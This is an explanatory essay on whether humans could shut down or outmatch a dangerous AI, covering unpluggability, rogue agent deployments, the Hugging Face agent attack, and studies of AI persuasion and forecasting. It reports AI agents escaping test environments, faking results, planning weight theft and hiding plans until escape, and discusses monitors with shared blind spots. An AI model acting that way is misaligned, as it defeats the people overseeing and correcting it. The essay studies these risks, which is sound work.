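Officials at the British Foreign Office asked an AI safety researcher whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer became the LessWrong post *Un-unpluggability*, which lists six properties that make something hard to switch off. Any one of them may be sufficient if it is strong enough. The system may gain power too quickly, gain it unnoticed, have no single point of failure, have other things depending on it, defend itself, or spread. To switch it off, people would therefore have to notice the danger in time, agree to act, and be able to live without it.

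If these three conditions were independent and all necessary, each would have to hold about 89% of the time for the shut-down to succeed 70% of the time, as in the top row of the invented table. They probably aren't independent, because people who rely on a system are slower to agree that it is dangerous.

Whether people can respond in time depends on how much warning they get and how fast they react. According to the post, early warning can make up for slow reactions, as when astronomers track a meteorite years ahead, and quick reactions can make up for a lack of warning, as when somebody escapes a flash flood. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of their book, expect people to have neither advantage against a smarter-than-human AI. They argue that it would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it had escaped, and they doubt that its developers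 would notice.

The Hugging Face attack shows that people can be slow to see how large a problem is even when the AI is not superintelligent. People at first thought one or two agents were responsible. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the later investigation found about 700, active over six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

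Participants were also slow to learn an important fact in an exercise run by RAND, an American research institute. They played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying the attacker was a key need before they could shape an international response, and that they learned about a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. Such a delay matters most if the system is spreading. At an invented rate of one doubling per day, one copy would become 128 in a week and more than 16,000 in two.

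So far, AI agents seem to lack the means to survive a determined attempt to shut them down. METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. According to a summary of the report, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they run without their developers' permission, but not the means to make these deployments highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. This is reassuring about the models of that time, but only for cases where people have noticed a rogue deployment and are trying to stop it.

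The second condition is agreement, and the post raises the question of who "we" are in "we can just unplug it". A data centre's owner, its customers and the government of the country it is in may all want different things. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies are reluctant to switch off something that earns them money. They say that when developers saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

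A company that wanted to stop could switch off its own system without asking its rivals. But shutting down AI systems in several countries would require governments to agree while the evidence was still disputed, and each would worry that the others were keeping theirs running.

The third condition is being able to live without the system. A bank is too big to fail when its failure would do too much damage to everyone else, and the same could become true of AI. Shutting an AI down would also hurt particular people, who would then have a reason to resist. The post predicts that the earliest resistance will come as much from emotional attachment to AI companions as from economic dependence, and calls it risky to let people treat AI systems as friends or partners. In one commenter's scenario, people come to rely on many narrow AI systems until switching them off is unthinkable, even if everyone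 agrees there is a 1% chance that they will lead to extinction. A more general AI then emerges inside one of them and inherits people's dependence on these systems.

Once an AI had spread around the world, the remaining ways to stop it would also hurt people badly. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI systems built to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none was reliable and all risked catastrophic collateral damage.

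The post suggests avoiding dependence on AI systems that are becoming more capable and are still unproven, and planning in advance how to limit the harm of switching one off. A hospital, for example, could prepare to run on paper records for a week if it lost its software. These precautions cost money every year. They are cheapest before people rely on the systems, but the evidence that anyone will need to switch them off is also weakest then.

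## Human numbers, tools and stored knowledge

In a conflict with an AI, most people would use computers, and many of those computers would run AI programs too. Sceptics therefore say that a superintelligence would face several billion people with capable machines and an inherited, cumulative culture, so comparing it with a single human mind is a mistake.

### Short-term tools against a long-term planner

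The most detailed version of this argument is in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a late 2022 essay by Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, and Edelman. The essay grants that AI may one day far outperform today's humans in many fields, and may even pursue goals of its own for years. But it argues that to take control, AI would have to be more powerful than the humans of that time, who would have AI as well.

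Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals. A short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own, such as a won chess game or a bridge design that carries a given load. A long-term goal needs a strategy that takes years to pay off, such as raising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. The second firm would have a large advantage only if AI were much better than people at long-term strategy, and they doubt that it would be.

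Barak and Edelman argue that the real world is chaotic, meaning that small errors in a forecast grow until it is worthless. Suppose errors double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times more exact then extend the forecast by about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. Making the measurements another 1,000 times more exact adds only another 20 days. They expect much the same in politics and business, which depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. Beyond some point, a far more intelligent planner would do no better than a simple rule of thumb.

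They also cite data on Swedish men who took tests on entering the army. Chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, one would expect the best-paid leaders to have the highest scores. This is good evidence that people can lead without exceptional test scores, but weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Companies also choose executives for their contacts and experience.

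One reader commented that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that works, so the essay would have to rule out all of them. Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. A sailor can't forecast the wind for the next month, but he can reach port by adjusting the sails every hour. An AI that noticed and responded to changes sooner than its rivals could gain ground the same way, without needing a plan that humans couldn't follow. Barak and Edelman could answer that short-term AI would help humans respond quickly too, but then their argument depends on how good those tools would be.

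The essay's argument about training has held up less well. It is that an AI rewarded only at the end of a long task has little to learn from, because if each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI completes a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time. When the essay came out, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. It has since produced the reasoning models that tried to cheat against Stockfish. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter sceptical of superintelligence, acknowledged mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

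### Grace on tools and headroom

Grace makes a similar point about tools. She calls human-level ability a moving target, because what people can do changes with the tools they have. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022.

She sees three advantages that an agent might keep over a person with equivalent tools. Some abilities may be impossible to build into a tool without creating an agent. An agent also knows the final goal at every step, while a tool has information about only its part of the job. Finally, using one's own mind takes less effort than using a tool, as when someone compares prices in a shop by multiplying in his head. This last advantage matters little for large decisions such as choosing a mortgage, when a person has time to get out a calculator.

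On this account, people with tools would do nearly as well as an agent on big, slow projects such as scientific research. But Grace expects agents to have a substantial advantage in quick exchanges with people and in fast-changing strategic situations. An open conflict could easily be such a situation.

Her other doubt is about how much headroom there is for improvement. People already get perhaps 95% of the possible value from a fork, and no amount of intelligence could make one twice as good. Tasks that people do inefficiently have more headroom. Before calculators existed, someone could have predicted that machines would beat humans at arithmetic, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads.

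Contests between opponents also have a lot of headroom in one sense, because a small improvement can decide who wins. But if both sides improve equally, neither gains an advantage. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now. This would happen only if both sides could get lawyers of about the same quality.

### AI as normal technology

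In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the comparison with a second species altogether. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they class it as a normal technology alongside electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products and to change how they work. They also expect people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI systems, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

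Narayanan and Kapoor also think that human limitations are rarely as severe in real-world tasks as they are in chess. They expect trained people to be close to the limit already at forecasting events such as elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests. They do not expect AI to forecast meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple tools.

They have since defended the essay more than they have revised it. In a guide published in September 2025 on AI as Normal Technology, they present it as a worldview that competes with the superintelligence worldview, and note that each can seem obviously true to those who hold it. They find it strange that interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. This is reasonable, but it makes the two predictions more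 important, because evidence can contradict them.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. European expansion in Africa was also slow for centuries and then very fast.

### One champion against the world

Chess offers a test of numbers with almost no tools. In June 1999 Kasparov, then still world champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to take part. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined in. Four young players recommended moves, and voters analysed the game on a public forum, which Kasparov could read. He won in 62 moves after four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

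In April 2025 Magnus Carlsen played the World on Chess.com, again with 24 hours per move. The game was freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings. About 143,000 people took part. After 32 moves and just over six weeks, the World forced a draw by repeating the position three times. Another former champion, Viswanathan Anand, had beaten a team of nearly 70,000 in a similar game the year before.

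Three games with one draw are very little evidence, but most of the voters were amateurs who would have had almost no chance against Carlsen on their own. Voting can help because people make different mistakes. Suppose a position offers two plausible moves and each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. If they decide independently, the majority chooses it about 98% of the time. But if the better move looks wrong to most people and each voter has only a 40% chance of choosing it, the majority chooses it about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

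Discussion can overcome this problem if a few strong players find the move and convince the rest. In 1999 Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old adviser to the World team, organised much of its analysis and suggested the new tenth move that made the game so complicated. The team was strong partly because its best analysts could reach the other voters. The rules also gave it a day to agree on each move.

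### Correspondence chess with engines

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so every player has superhuman tools. In the world championship final that Jon Edwards won in 2022, close to nine in ten games were draws. In more recent top events, nearly every game has been a draw. Many of the leading players are amateurs who would lose to a grandmaster in an ordinary game.

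Human players still choose the opening, decide which lines deserve days of computer time, and look for fortresses and other positions that engines misjudge. They also try to steer the game towards positions where an opponent who trusts his engine too much might go wrong. These skills once won games, but opponents now rarely make the mistakes that such play is meant to exploit.

Humans could improve on an engine's play when engines were weaker. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which several grandmasters also had computer help. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which engine to consult and when. Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans no longer improved the team's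 play.

The draws in correspondence chess support the sceptics' claim that equal tools can remove a huge gap, but they also result from the nature of chess, which is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly. Organisers of matches between top engines start the games from lopsided openings because nearly all of them would otherwise be draws. A player with a slightly weaker engine can therefore make small mistakes and still draw. Nobody knows whether an open contest allows a similar margin for error, and in a struggle over power stations or money a small disadvantage could grow.

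### Copies, shared faults and slow decisions

Numbers might also favour the AI. Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. This is possible because training takes vastly more computation than running the finished system. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy working at human speed needs 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of copies is

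10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argues that the copies could earn money, buy more computers and recruit human allies.

Both inputs are uncertain, and if a copy needs a hundred times as much computation, there would be only about 3 million copies. The computers would also have an owner, who would normally have all the copies doing paid work. Grace explicitly makes takeover depend on the total capability of AI systems. Systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, she writes, but systems that together match a million human civilisations probably can. She adds that only the share of this capability aimed at seizing power counts, and that a long period in which AI does little of the world's thinking would give people practice in controlling it.

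Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so they lack one advantage of the crowds that played Kasparov and Carlsen. A human who learned the ring attack could have used it against every copy of KataGo. But most work doesn't depend on voting, and hundreds of millions of identical engineers could still get a great deal done.

Human tools can share faults too. Suppose two monitoring programs each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, 10% do. The risk is realistic, since the ring attack worked on both KataGo and Leela Zero, which different people had built. A tool with the same unwanted goals as the AI it was watching might even help hide the attack.

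Barak and Edelman's two firms compete on equal terms partly because the human-led firm has a single chief executive. Humanity would have to coordinate thousands of governments and companies, without a guaranteed 24 hours for each move. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded a similar point in May 2026. They want governments to improve resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, but they say this requires many decision-makers to work together, and that the US federal government is not known for coordinating well.

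### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that AI would be much better than people at manipulation, and compared the task to getting a dog to give up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested something close to this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

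| Persuader | Average shift compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 14 points |

The debaters chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The highest of 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' effects was 4 points below the AI's average.

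Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the debaters a chance to adapt. Forty-three of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by about four points.

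The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters in the first experiment took a minute and a half to send 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as those debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds. The AI's advantage seems to come from delivering more information, which a person typing unaided cannot match through practice.

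The human persuaders in the experiments had no AI tools during the conversations, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. The experiments therefore don't test the contest Barak and Edelman describe, in which people would use such tools. A campaigner who could send AI-written messages would probably do about as well as the AI, but he might then add as little as a human partner now adds to a chess engine. The listeners had no help either, and whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims the partner made. The researchers checked the claims with an automated program, and a listener with a similar program might have been harder to mislead.

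In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

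These results show more room for improvement in persuasion than Barak and Edelman expected. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's interests, and giving away a few pence hardly is. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI might do worse when competing with a friend or a family doctor.

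### Forecasting

AI has caught up quickly in forecasting. In the summer of 2025 a program from the company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and it came fourth that autumn. If recent trends continue, the best programs will be well ahead of the best human forecasters in 2027.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes buying a forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It gave 7%, and a rival program gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, said 5–10% depending on how she read the question. The three agree closely, but nobody can say who is right until 2040. The essay also warns that forecasting ability is hard to measure, partly because some questions are much easier than others. The rival program's makers claim to have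 multiplied their starting money 100,000-fold on Kalshi, a prediction market. If true, that would be a better test than one question.

Even if people are close to the limit of accuracy, a better forecaster could gain a lot. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. Despite this small difference, if a market charges 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, the better forecaster makes an average profit of 10 cents per bet. He can repeat this on other events until no one will bet against him.

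Accuracy therefore has little room to improve, while profit has more, as in any contest where the aim is to be better than the other side. Human traders with equally good forecasting programs would remove that profit by moving the price to 70 cents. This is Grace's pattern of both sides improving, and it again requires everyone to have access to the better programs.

### Where AI still depends on people

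Today's systems are less independent than some announcements suggest. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not said how many attempts it took to write. The agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, so Google added safeguards and ran the task again. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, and many examples are public. Google released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company could check how much of the code was new or how much people had helped.

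Consistency is another weakness. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two tools can both be right 90% of the time and still differ greatly in usefulness. If a tool always fails on the same kind of case, a hospital can send those cases to a doctor, but if it fails at random, someone has to check every answer.

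Unreliability limits what an AI acting alone could do, but it also limits the tools people would use against it. An unreliable attacker can often try again after a failure, whereas a monitoring program that fails at random may miss the one attack that matters.

### What would let human tools keep pace

Wide access is one requirement. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of programs that automatically search software for security flaws. These have been superhuman for years, and anyone can download them. They mostly helped defenders, who knew their own systems better than outsiders and could test them more thoroughly. The transition was still rough, since for a time a fifteen-year-old could bring down major websites. According to the newsletter, AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, because many of them can't defend themselves well. Slow adoption, though reassuring about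 jobs, makes this worse because attackers can use a new model at once, while a hospital may need years to change its software.

Defenders would also need access to new models before attackers get them. If defenders take six months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a three-month head start cuts their exposure from six months to three. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations this kind of early access, and the newsletter calls such efforts important but insufficient. By the newsletter's estimate, freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, so any head start is short.

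A head start with a new model works against human attackers, who have to wait for it. It works much less well if the new model is itself the attacker, because the defenders would then have to rely on an older, weaker system or on the model they were worried about. For Barak and Edelman's argument to hold in that case, the previous generation of tools would have to be good enough, as a slightly weaker engine is in correspondence chess.

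Finally, people would need to trust the tools, or at least be able to check their work. Barak and Edelman are optimistic about this, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A simple program can verify a long mathematical proof that a complex AI discovered, and the same technique can prove that software has no flaws of a particular kind. They suggest that AI tools could greatly increase the amount of software protected this way.

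Strategic advice is harder to check. Barak and Edelman doubt that company boards would blindly trust an AI whose strategy had no explanation short enough to follow. But *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an interview in which Narayanan described a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If they did so without being able to check the advice, AI would in practice be running their firms.
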